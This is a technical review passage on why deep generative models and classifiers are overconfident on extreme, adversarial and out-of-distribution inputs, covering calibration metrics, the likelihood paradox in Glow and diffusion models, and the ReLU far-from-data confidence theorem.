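# Overconfidence of deep generative models on extreme and out-of-distribution inputs: explanations and calibration remedies

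## What it means for a generative model to be overconfident

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns the probability distribution of a dataset and can draw new samples from it. Image generators and large language models are the best-known examples, but forecasters also use such models to produce rainfall scenarios, and engineers use them to flag unusual machine readings. Because the model has learned a distribution, it assigns some degree of certainty to whatever it produces or receives, and it is overconfident when that certainty is higher than the facts warrant. Overconfidence matters most on inputs unlike the training data, where people most need a warning.

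Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, contrast generative models with discriminative ones, which learn only to predict one quantity from another, such as the label of a picture from its pixels. A generative model has the harder job of learning how all the variables vary together. Training usually means adjusting the network until the training examples are as probable as possible under the model. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, show that this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch between the data distribution and the model's:

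$$D_{KL}(p_{data}\,\|\,p_{model}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}\left[\log p_{data}(x) - \log p_{model}(x)\right]$$

The average covers only the data. If the model gives zero probability to a region where data occur, the divergence becomes infinite, so training heavily penalizes such omissions. The objective has no term for regions where data never occur. The only constraint there is that the model's total probability must equal one, so the probabilities it assigns far from the data can vary widely.

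### How four families of model represent a distribution

An autoregressive model splits each data point into a sequence of parts and predicts each part from the ones before it. By the chain rule, the probability of the whole is $p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$. In a large language model, the parts are tokens, which are words or word fragments. Each factor is a proper distribution by construction, so the product is too, and the model can compute it exactly. Sampling is slow because the model has to generate the parts one at a time.

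A normalizing flow starts from simple random noise $z$, usually Gaussian, and pushes it through a series of invertible steps $f$ to produce data. To find the density of an input $x$, one runs the steps backwards and corrects for stretching:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The determinant measures how much the backward map expands or shrinks a tiny volume around $x$. For example, if $f$ doubled a single number, the outputs would spread over twice the length and their density would halve. A flow computes density exactly, but its steps must be invertible, which restricts the architecture.

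A variational autoencoder (VAE) also starts from noise, a hidden code $z$ drawn from a simple prior distribution $p(z)$. Its decoder maps the code to a distribution over data, $p(x|z)$, whereas a flow would map it to a single point. The density of an input is therefore an average over all possible codes, $p(x) = \int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz$, which is intractable for a realistic network. To get around this, an encoder, $q(z|x)$, estimates which codes are likely to have produced each input.

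A diffusion model replaces the learned encoder with a fixed one. Its forward process mixes Gaussian noise into a data point $x_0$ in many small steps until almost nothing else is left. At step $i$ the result is $x_i = a_i x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_i^2}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise and $a_i$ shrinks towards zero. A network learns to undo these steps, in practice by predicting $\varepsilon$, and generates samples by starting from pure noise and denoising it step by step. Lai and colleagues class diffusion models with VAEs because both train on a bound on the log-density, while autoregressive models and flows maximise the log-density itself. Generative adversarial networks only define a way to sample, without giving a density that can be evaluated.

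### The training objective of a VAE

The VAE's bound carries the name evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\log p(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] \;-\; D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The reconstruction term rewards the decoder for assigning high density to the original input given its code. The KL term keeps the encoder's codes close to the prior. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) explains that without the KL term, the model reduces to an ordinary autoencoder, whose codes follow no known distribution and are hard to sample. When the encoder is Gaussian with mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ for each component $j$ of the code, and the prior is a standard normal, the KL term equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log\sigma_j^2 - 1)$. It is zero when every mean is 0 and every variance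 is 1.

Kingma and Welling show that the gap between an input's log-density and the lower bound that a VAE reports is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes, $q(z|x)$, and the true distribution of codes given the input. A low reported value for a strange input may therefore reflect a bad encoder as much as a low density.

For overconfidence, the important part is the decoder variance. A Gaussian decoder with mean $\mu(z)$ and variance $\sigma^2$ gives an input of $D$ values the log-density

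$$\log p(x|z) = -\frac{\|x-\mu(z)\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

Practitioners often fix $\sigma^2$ at a small constant, which turns the reconstruction term into a squared error. The constant still matters because, as *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) points out, choosing the weight between the two terms of the objective amounts to choosing this variance. If training sets a single $\sigma^2$ instead, the best value is the mean squared error on the training data. For example, if reconstructions of training images typically miss each pixel by 0.05, $\sigma$ settles at 0.05. If an unfamiliar image is then reconstructed with errors of 0.3, the true pixel values lie six standard deviations from the decoder's mean, because $\sigma$ is still 0.05. A decoder that can vary $\sigma$ with the code might widen it for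 such an image, but it was never trained to do so.

### Four meanings of confidence

Writers use "confidence" for quantities that behave differently. The most familiar is the probability a model assigns to a label or an answer. A classifier might assign 0.9 to "dog", or a language model might assign 0.9 to "yes". The model is overconfident if fewer than 90% of the answers it assigns 0.9 are correct.

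For a continuous quantity such as tomorrow's rainfall, a narrower prediction interval means a more confident model. A model that predicts a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ implies a 90% interval of $\mu \pm 1.645\sigma$. The model is overconfident if this interval is too narrow, so that the true value falls outside it more than 10% of the time. A VAE whose decoder variance is too small is overconfident in this way about every pixel.

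People also treat the density a model assigns to an input as confidence. They take a high density as a sign that an image resembles the training data, so they call a model overconfident when it assigns high density to something from an entirely different source. The term is looser in this use because an input's density can't be checked against a record of right and wrong answers. The only mistake may be the reader's inference that a high-density input resembles the training data.

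That step is risky because density is probability per unit of volume, so a high density over a tiny volume can amount to very little probability. Suppose a distribution on a line has a spike of density 1,000 over a width of one millionth, with the remaining probability spread evenly over a length of 2. The spike is about 2,000 times denser than anywhere else, but only about one sample in a thousand would fall in it. This difference between density and probability makes the likelihood paradox possible, in which a model assigns out-of-distribution data a higher density than its own training data but never generates such data. Density also depends on units. Rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies the density by 255 once for each pixel value and lowers the bits per dimension (the negative log-density in bits, divided by the number of input values) by about 8, even though the images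 are the same.

A model can also be overconfident about extreme values by giving them too little probability, such as a one-in-a-million chance per day for an event that happens once in a thousand days. This can happen even when its ordinary intervals are accurate. Suppose the true values follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a Gaussian and tails that fall off more slowly, and a model fits a Gaussian with exactly the right mean and variance. The model's 90% interval will contain 90.2% of outcomes. But the model will assign a probability of 1 in 1.7 million to values more than five standard deviations from the mean, when the true probability is about 1 in 1,200.

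### Measuring calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every $p$ between 0 and 1, a fraction $p$ of its predictions with confidence $p$ are correct. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be right. Confidence varies continuously, so no finite test set can verify this exactly. The usual workaround is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare, in each bin, the average confidence with the accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the bin's share of the $n$ predictions:

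$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\,acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\,\right|$$

Here is a made-up case with 100 predictions in three bins.

| Predictions in bin | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.045 |

The ECE is 0.010 + 0.015 + 0.045 = 0.07. Because the ECE uses absolute values, it does not show that this model is overconfident in the upper two bins and underconfident in the lowest. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.09. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, observes that a well-trained network puts most of its predictions in the top bins, so the nearly empty lower bins hardly affect the ECE. An adaptive version of ECE sets the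 bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of predictions.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence isn't useful. The model in the table is right on 76 of 100 inputs. If it reported a confidence of 0.76 every time, its ECE would be zero, but a user couldn't tell which 24 answers to distrust. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) treats this as a way of cheating calibration.

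The corresponding measure for intervals is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. A calibrated model's 90% intervals have 90% coverage, and its 50% intervals have 50% coverage. If a model gives 90% intervals for 100 rainfall forecasts and only 72 of the intervals contain the amount that fell, the model is overconfident. Valdenegro-Toro lists an enormous variance as another cheat, since the intervals then always contain the true value. Such a model is badly underconfident by the strict definition, because its 90% intervals have 100% coverage, but it would pass any test that required only coverage of at least 90%.

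Probabilities of extreme values are harder to check. If a model puts the chance of a downpour of a given size at 1 in 1,000 per day, 10,000 days of records should contain about ten. If it puts the chance at 1 in a million, the same records should contain none, but finding none is weak evidence that the figure is right.

### Noise, ignorance and unusual inputs

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a person who repeatedly measures a table with a ruler. The readings differ slightly, and taking more of them does not make the ruler less noisy. His example of epistemic uncertainty is a classifier trained on pictures of 100 dogs and one cat. It fails on many cats, but training on more pictures of cats would fix this.

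A generative model can estimate aleatoric uncertainty well and omit epistemic uncertainty. The standard Gaussian loss sums $\log\sigma^2 + (y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$ over the training examples, so it fits $\sigma$ to the scatter of the data around the predictions. Valdenegro-Toro notes that this captures only aleatoric uncertainty. Ideally, epistemic uncertainty would be near zero close to the training data and grow with distance from them. In his illustration, a model learns a sine curve from inputs between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, and outside that range its predictions diverge from the curve while its uncertainty band widens. A good model should behave this way, but nothing in an ordinary network forces its uncertainty to grow outside the training range.

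An input can be "away from the training data" in several ways. For a model of a river's daily flow trained on forty years of records, a flood larger than almost anything in those records is an extreme input, meaning one from the rare outer range of the training distribution or beyond it. Readings from a different river are out-of-distribution (OOD), even if each number looks ordinary. An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model fail, often through changes too small for a person to notice, such as slight edits to the gauge readings that make the model miss a flood. These categories can overlap. For example, a record flood after engineers have rebuilt the channel is both extreme and OOD.

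The distinction affects what counts as a correct answer. The great flood on the original river has a true probability, which the model could in principle learn from enough data. But the training distribution doesn't determine how confident the model should be in its predictions for readings from another river. Good average performance on randomly drawn inputs gives little protection against adversarial ones, because an attacker searches for the worst case.

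### Why good averages do not vouch for a single input

Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions, so a single answer given at 0.9 confidence is consistent with perfect calibration whether it is right or wrong. Calibration also depends on the distribution the inputs come from. Unfamiliar inputs violate the assumption that training, validation and test data all follow the same distribution. Guo and colleagues state this assumption for the correction methods they test, including temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by one constant fitted on held-out data.

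Averages can also hide a small group of very bad predictions. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, all with confidence 0.9. Of these, 990 are on familiar inputs, and 891 of those (90%) are correct. The other ten are on unfamiliar inputs, and all are wrong. Overall accuracy is 0.891, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.009, which most practitioners would consider excellent. On the unfamiliar inputs, however, confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.9.

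Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate labels and uses held-out examples to decide how large the set must be. With $n$ such examples and a target of 90%, the set is guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability between 0.9 and $0.9 + 1/(n+1)$; with 999 examples, the range is 0.900 to 0.901. Penso stresses that this probability is an average over all possible test points, that coverage may be better or worse for particular ones, and that a method that assumes nothing about the shape of the data distribution provably cannot guarantee coverage for each separate input. Even the average guarantee requires the test input to come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, so it does not apply to out-of-distribution inputs.

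## How models respond to adversarial and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers first documented confident mistakes on strange inputs in image classifiers. Many people expected generative models to handle such inputs better because these models also learn how the inputs are distributed.

### Classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it a chosen wrong label. For an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, they searched for the change $r$ that solves

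$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that a nearly invisible change was enough to cause a misclassification for every image tested. In one demonstration, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the changes averaged 0.0065 per pixel, less than two steps on the usual 0–255 scale.

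Small changes tailored to fool a network do far more damage than random noise. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, tailored changes averaging 0.058 per pixel cut one small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that Szegedy and colleagues had trained on entirely separate data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that linear classifiers have the same weakness, so it isn't unique to deep networks.

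Adversarially altered images still look like ordinary photographs or digits. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) instead produced images that people cannot recognize. They randomly mutated a population of images and kept those that raised the classifier's confidence in some class. Within 50 generations, a digit classifier labelled patches of static as digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet's median confidence reached only 21.59% on static, but 88.11% on evolved regular patterns with symmetries and repeated shapes, about the same as its confidence on real photographs.

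One remedy is to retrain the classifier with the fooling images as an extra class. This worked fairly well for AlexNet, where the median confidence of newly evolved images fell to 11.7%, but fifteen rounds of retraining made no difference for the digit classifier. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that fooling images get high confidence because a classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, which gives each class a region much larger than the part its training examples occupy. An image far from the region's boundaries can get high confidence even if nothing like it occurred in training.

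Classifiers can be highly confident on unfamiliar images even when nobody has searched for images that fool them. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a digit classifier, and its confidence averaged 91%. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, averaged 72% confidence on pictures of scenes that belonged to none of those classes.

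The confidence was still lower than on familiar images, so Hendrycks and Gimpel built a detector that flags any input whose top probability falls below a threshold. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher top probability than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. The detector reached 95% on the scenes and 90% on the noise, but only 61% at telling weblogs from newspaper text when applied to a grammar tagger trained on newspapers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this work with coining "out-of-distribution detection" and describes its method as still hard to beat five years later.

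### Attacks on variational autoencoders

A VAE's output is a whole image, so an attacker has to make the decoder draw the wrong picture. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, took an original image $x$ and an unrelated target image, and searched for a distortion $d$ that minimises

$$D_{KL}\left(q(z|x+d)\,\|\,q(z|x_{target})\right) + C\|d\|$$

The first term pulls the altered image's hidden code towards the target's, and the constant $C$ sets how heavily visible distortion is penalized. The attack works on the code because direct attacks on the output only blurred it.

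They tried 25 pairs of images under each setup, on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of cropped photographs of house numbers. Distortions as small as those that fool classifiers barely changed the reconstructions. Before the attack saturated, moving closer to the target required proportionally more distortion. By tuning $C$ by hand, they could find altered images that still resembled the original but whose reconstructions looked much like the target. Even so, they judged VAEs much harder to fool than classifiers. The difference may come partly from the classifier's last layer, which converts raw scores to probabilities. The raw scores showed the same proportional trade-off, but the conversion turns it into a sudden jump.

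Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, had more success, mostly against VAE-GANs, which are VAEs trained with an extra network to produce sharper images. They altered 100 handwritten digits other than 0 so that their codes approached the average code of a 0, and almost all were reconstructed as zeros. Random noise of the same size did not noticeably change the reconstructions. On SVHN, 11 of 12 altered house numbers were reconstructed as 0. This slightly overstates the attack's success, since two of the 12 altered inputs already looked like zeros and two more could pass for either the original digit or a 0. With photographs of celebrities, most reconstructions closely matched a different face that the attackers had chosen.

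Kos and colleagues consider a sender who compresses images with a VAE and a receiver who decodes them. An attacker alters a picture of a kitten so that its code decodes to a request for money. The receiver can't detect this because only the code arrives. Anyone who had the altered picture could compare it with the reconstruction and see the mismatch, which would also lower the reconstruction term in the VAE's bound on the log-density. The attacks therefore show that a VAE can produce a clean image of the wrong thing, but they don't show whether its density would have revealed the alteration.

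*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) describes attacks on the latent code as the best-performing attacks on VAEs in the literature. These attacks can also be used defensively. PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze add small perturbations to pictures to prevent unauthorised edits, and *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) tests the VAE inside the image generator Stable Diffusion against these tools.

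### Bishop's proposal to reject inputs of low density

In 1994, Christopher Bishop suggested measuring how novel each input is, as a general defence against unfamiliar inputs. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* addresses a problem in industry, where a company can test a network thoroughly and still not know whether its outputs will stay reliable in routine use. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important source of error, and demonstrated his measure on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

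Density thresholding uses a second model, alongside the predictive network, to estimate the density $p(x)$ of the training inputs. The user picks a threshold and rejects any input whose log-density falls below it. The rationale is that the predictive network has seen few or no examples where the density is low, so its output there should not be trusted. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) points out that the threshold is one-sided, so an input is never rejected for having a high density. It also describes an early success in which a model of four classes detected data from a fifth, but suggests that the result may be due to coincidence or to the low dimension of the inputs, which had only 16 numbers each.

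Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a generative model could address the weakness they had found by recognising fooling images from their low $p(x)$ and reducing confidence in their labels. They couldn't test this in 2014 because generative models didn't yet scale to large photographs. A few years later, the models were good enough to test the idea on small ones.

### House numbers that outscore the training data

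Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested Glow, a normalizing flow, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density.

| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
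| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant grey | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |
| FashionMNIST | Constant black | 0.339 |
| FashionMNIST | Random noise | 8.686 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, assigned higher density to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 test images. The gap was 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 pixel values in an image, which is a density ratio of about $2^{3300}$. Overfitting can't explain the gap, because the training images scored only slightly better than the test images, at 3.386 bits per dimension. Outliers can't explain it either, because the whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted toward higher density.

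Bishop's rule would still reject random noise, because its density was very low. But it would accept the house numbers and the blank grey square, which had the highest density of all. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC below 10% for this pair of datasets, so flagging images with high density instead would have worked much better.

The effect disappears when the datasets are swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density than house numbers, and a Glow trained on MNIST did the same to FashionMNIST, so Bishop's rule works in those cases. Nalisnick and colleagues found more failures when they trained on larger datasets. A model trained on celebrity faces gave SVHN a higher density than faces. A model trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave SVHN a much higher density than ImageNet images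 and CIFAR-10 a modestly higher one.

Changing the type of model did not remove the effect. PixelCNN, an autoregressive model that predicts one pixel at a time, and a VAE both assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, and to MNIST than to FashionMNIST. Stopping training early did not help either, because the gap was present throughout training.

The volume term in the flow's density formula, which corrects for stretching, was a more specific possible cause. When Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the formula's two terms separately, the log-density of the noise $z$ was slightly lower for SVHN, as one would hope, but the volume term was much higher. They therefore built a constant-volume Glow, in which the layers that normally shift and rescale pixel values could only shift them. The remaining layers stretched space equally for every image, so the volume term was the same for all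 of them, but SVHN still got the higher density.

In their last attempt, they trained an ensemble of five Glows from different random starting points and averaged the densities, $p(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} p(x;\theta_m)$, where $\theta_m$ stands for the parameters of model $m$. The results were nearly identical to those of a single model, although the average should have been more reliable if the models had made different errors.

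### The argument from smaller variance

Nalisnick and colleagues offered a derivation to explain why the effect was so stubborn. Let $p^*$ be the distribution of the training data and $q$ the foreign one. The foreign data get the higher average log-density when

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] > 0$$

To estimate this difference, they approximate $\log p$ near some point $x_0$ by a quadratic, with slope $g$ and matrix of second derivatives $H$:

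$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^{T}(x-x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_0)^{T}H(x-x_0)$$

Averaging over each distribution and subtracting removes the constant $\log p(x_0)$. If the two datasets have the same mean, and $x_0$ is that mean, the slope term vanishes too. What remains depends only on the covariances $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{H\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

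If the covariances are diagonal, the trace is a sum over pixel values, and each term is the curvature times the difference in variance (foreign minus training). If the log-density curves downwards and the foreign data have the smaller variance, both factors are negative, so each term is positive and the model assigns the foreign data higher likelihood on average.

A Gaussian model can also assign higher density to foreign inputs than to inputs that follow the model. Suppose the model assigns every pixel an independent standard normal distribution, and the foreign pixels have mean 0 but variance 0.25. The natural-log density of a foreign pixel is then higher on average by $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.25) = 0.375$ than that of a pixel that follows the model. Over 3,072 pixels, the average difference adds up to 1,152.

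For the constant-volume Glow, the curvature comes entirely from the Gaussian noise distribution, whose log-density has second derivative $-1/\sigma_\psi^2$, where $\sigma_\psi^2$ is its variance. In colour channel $c$ this is multiplied by $\alpha_c^2$, the square of a constant that depends on the model's weights. The variances, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions with pixels scaled to 0–1, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN's three channels and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10's. Putting them in gives

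$$\mathbb{E}_{SVHN}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{CIFAR}[\log p] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\left[12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right] \geq 0$$

Squares can't be negative, so the sign is the same whatever the weights. This would explain why neither longer training nor an ensemble helped, since every constant-volume Glow would make the same mistake. It also accounts for the asymmetry, because swapping the two datasets flips the sign. It also implies that shrinking an image's variance should raise its density. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, and the density of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose.

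The derivation rests on several assumptions, some of them shaky:

- The quadratic approximation is accurate only near $x_0$, and real images lie a long way from the average image.
- The means of the two datasets differ by up to 38 steps on the 0–255 scale. Nalisnick and colleagues considered this close enough.
- A diagonal covariance treats pixels as uncorrelated, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar.
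- The volume term must be constant. An ordinary Glow, like the one behind the table above, violates this.
- The curvature calculation ignores how the model's shifts, which neural networks compute from other parts of the image, vary with the input.

*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) tested the variance explanation by adding faint random noise to SVHN images and scoring them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The noise raised SVHN's pixel variance from 0.05023 to 0.05027, which implies a noise standard deviation of about 0.0064, or less than two steps on the 0–255 scale. SVHN's variance was still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, so the variance explanation predicts that SVHN should keep nearly all of its likelihood advantage. Instead, the noisy SVHN images scored below CIFAR-10.

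Strictly, the derivation covers only the constant-volume Glow, and Lu and colleagues used an ordinary one. But the variance argument is of interest mainly as an explanation of the general effect, which it fails to explain. Something in the fine texture of the images matters far more than their overall spread, and one leading candidate is the way flows use correlations between neighbouring pixels. Other researchers object to the test itself. They argue that familiar images belong to a model's typical set, the region that holds nearly all of its probability, and that this region need not include the points of highest density.

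### Diffusion models

Nalisnick and colleagues worked before diffusion models became the standard way to generate images. Newer evidence suggests that diffusion models also assign higher likelihoods to simple images, though how much harm this does depends on the metric.

Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several models, including a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The diffusion model gave the highest density to smooth images with plain backgrounds and the lowest to busy, textured ones. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with a ranking by JPEG-compressed size, smallest first, and 0.89 with the ranking from PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN. The same bias would favour house numbers, though this ranking covers only one dataset and doesn't repeat the comparison with them.

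In at least some models, the bias doesn't come from an abundance of simple training images. When Lu and colleagues trained a Glow model on a single complex picture, its ranking of the test images still correlated at 0.84 or higher with the fully trained Glow's ranking. The autoregressive model iGPT behaved similarly, but PixelCNN++ no longer showed the pattern.

Many detectors based on diffusion models avoid density altogether. They add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show that this can fail for a related reason. A model trained on celebrity faces also reconstructs house numbers plausibly, and the two sets of errors overlap heavily. For an ideal denoiser at a fixed noise level, they prove that

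$$\text{error on foreign images} - \text{error on familiar images} = (V_q - V_p) + M$$

where the errors are averages. $V_q$ is the error that would remain on foreign images even with the best denoiser for them, $V_p$ is the same quantity for familiar images, and $M \geq 0$ is the penalty for using a denoiser fitted to the wrong distribution. Suppose familiar images are intricate, with $V_p = 10$, and foreign ones plain, with $V_q = 4$. Even with a penalty of 3, the foreign images come back with an error of 7 against 10. Javid and colleagues found pairs of datasets in which the order inverts like this. Their own detector also measures how strongly the network's internal features react to small changes in the input, which improved the average AUROC by about six points over the strongest earlier methods.

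*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It treated trucks as the unfamiliar class of CIFAR-10 and passed a classifier's labels to a diffusion model, which estimated a likelihood for each. Even when the classifier confidently mislabelled a truck, the likelihood was much lower than for confident correct labels. However, trucks are about as complex as the other CIFAR-10 classes, so this test is unlikely to show the harm caused by assigning higher likelihoods to simpler images.

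*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) provides stronger evidence for density-based detection because its test sets for CIFAR-10 include both SVHN and MNIST. One of its density-based detectors placed in the top four by average rank among all the methods compared. A latent diffusion model works on a compressed representation of each image rather than its pixels. Density can therefore be a useful warning sign in a diffusion model, provided the representation discards enough of the pixel detail that gives plain images high density.

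## The view that confidence far from the data is only extrapolated

The simplest explanation for confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs is that training never corrected the confidence there. A network computes its confidence in the same way as its prediction. Training adjusts that confidence at the training inputs, and the network extrapolates it everywhere else. If the predictions are wrong away from the data, the confidence probably is too. On this view, the remedy is either to build networks whose confidence falls with distance from the data or to train the confidence on inputs outside the training data.

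### Why ReLU classifiers become certain far away

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common kind of classifier almost always becomes certain far from its training data, whereas arbitrary extrapolation might be expected to give low confidence about as often as high. Their theorem covers networks whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) and simple pooling operations. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region the same units are active, so the whole network reduces to a single linear formula.

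Now travel outwards from the origin along a ray through some input $x$. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot re-enter it. Since there are finitely many, the ray must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, class $k$ has the score $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $\alpha$ is the distance travelled in multiples of $x$, and $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants. The class $k^*$ whose score has the largest slope pulls away from the others at a constant rate. The softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one, then gives it the probability

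$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\,\alpha (v_l - v_{k^*})\cdot x \,+\, a_l - a_{k^*}}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1 \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

The theorem holds for almost every direction if no two classes have identical coefficients $v_k$ in the outer region. A normally trained network would almost always meet that condition.

Suppose a two-class classifier takes a single number $x$, and its training inputs lie between 0 and 3. In its outermost region, the scores are $0.5x$ for class A and $1 - 0.5x$ for class B. The difference is $x - 1$, so the confidence in A is $1/(1+e^{-(x-1)})$. That is 88% at $x = 3$, 99.3% at $x = 6$ and 99.995% at $x = 11$, although there were no training examples beyond 3. Temperature scaling only moves the overconfidence farther from the data. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers the confidence at $x = 11$ to 99.3%, but it reaches 99.995% again at $x = 21$.

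Not every classifier behaves like this. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each score is a weighted sum of bumps $e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$, one for each training point $x_l$. Far from all the training points every bump vanishes, the scores all approach zero, and the $K$ classes get nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues show that each probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training point satisfies

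$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}\right)$$

where $A$ is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With two classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 10$, the confidence is within one percentage point of 50% at a distance of 2.5. So certainty at a great distance is a property of the ReLU architecture, and another architecture can avoid it.

The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. The scaled images mostly fell outside the valid range of pixel values, but when the researchers clipped them back into it, at least 98.7% still got more than 95% confidence. The theorem doesn't explain why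 an ordinary photograph of an unfamiliar object gets high confidence, because such a photograph is far from the outer regions.

The same geometry applies to a predicted variance. Suppose a ReLU network outputs $\log\sigma^2$, as is common to keep the variance positive. Far enough along any ray, $\log\sigma^2$ is linear in distance, so the variance grows exponentially, shrinks exponentially or, if the slope is zero, stays constant. Training does not determine which of these happens. If $\log\sigma^2$ falls by 1 per unit of distance, the predicted standard deviation ten units beyond the data is about 150 times smaller than at the edge of the data.

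### Why a predicted variance shrinks

Predicted variances can also go wrong inside the training range. A network that predicts both a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ usually learns by minimising the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for one observation $y$ is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

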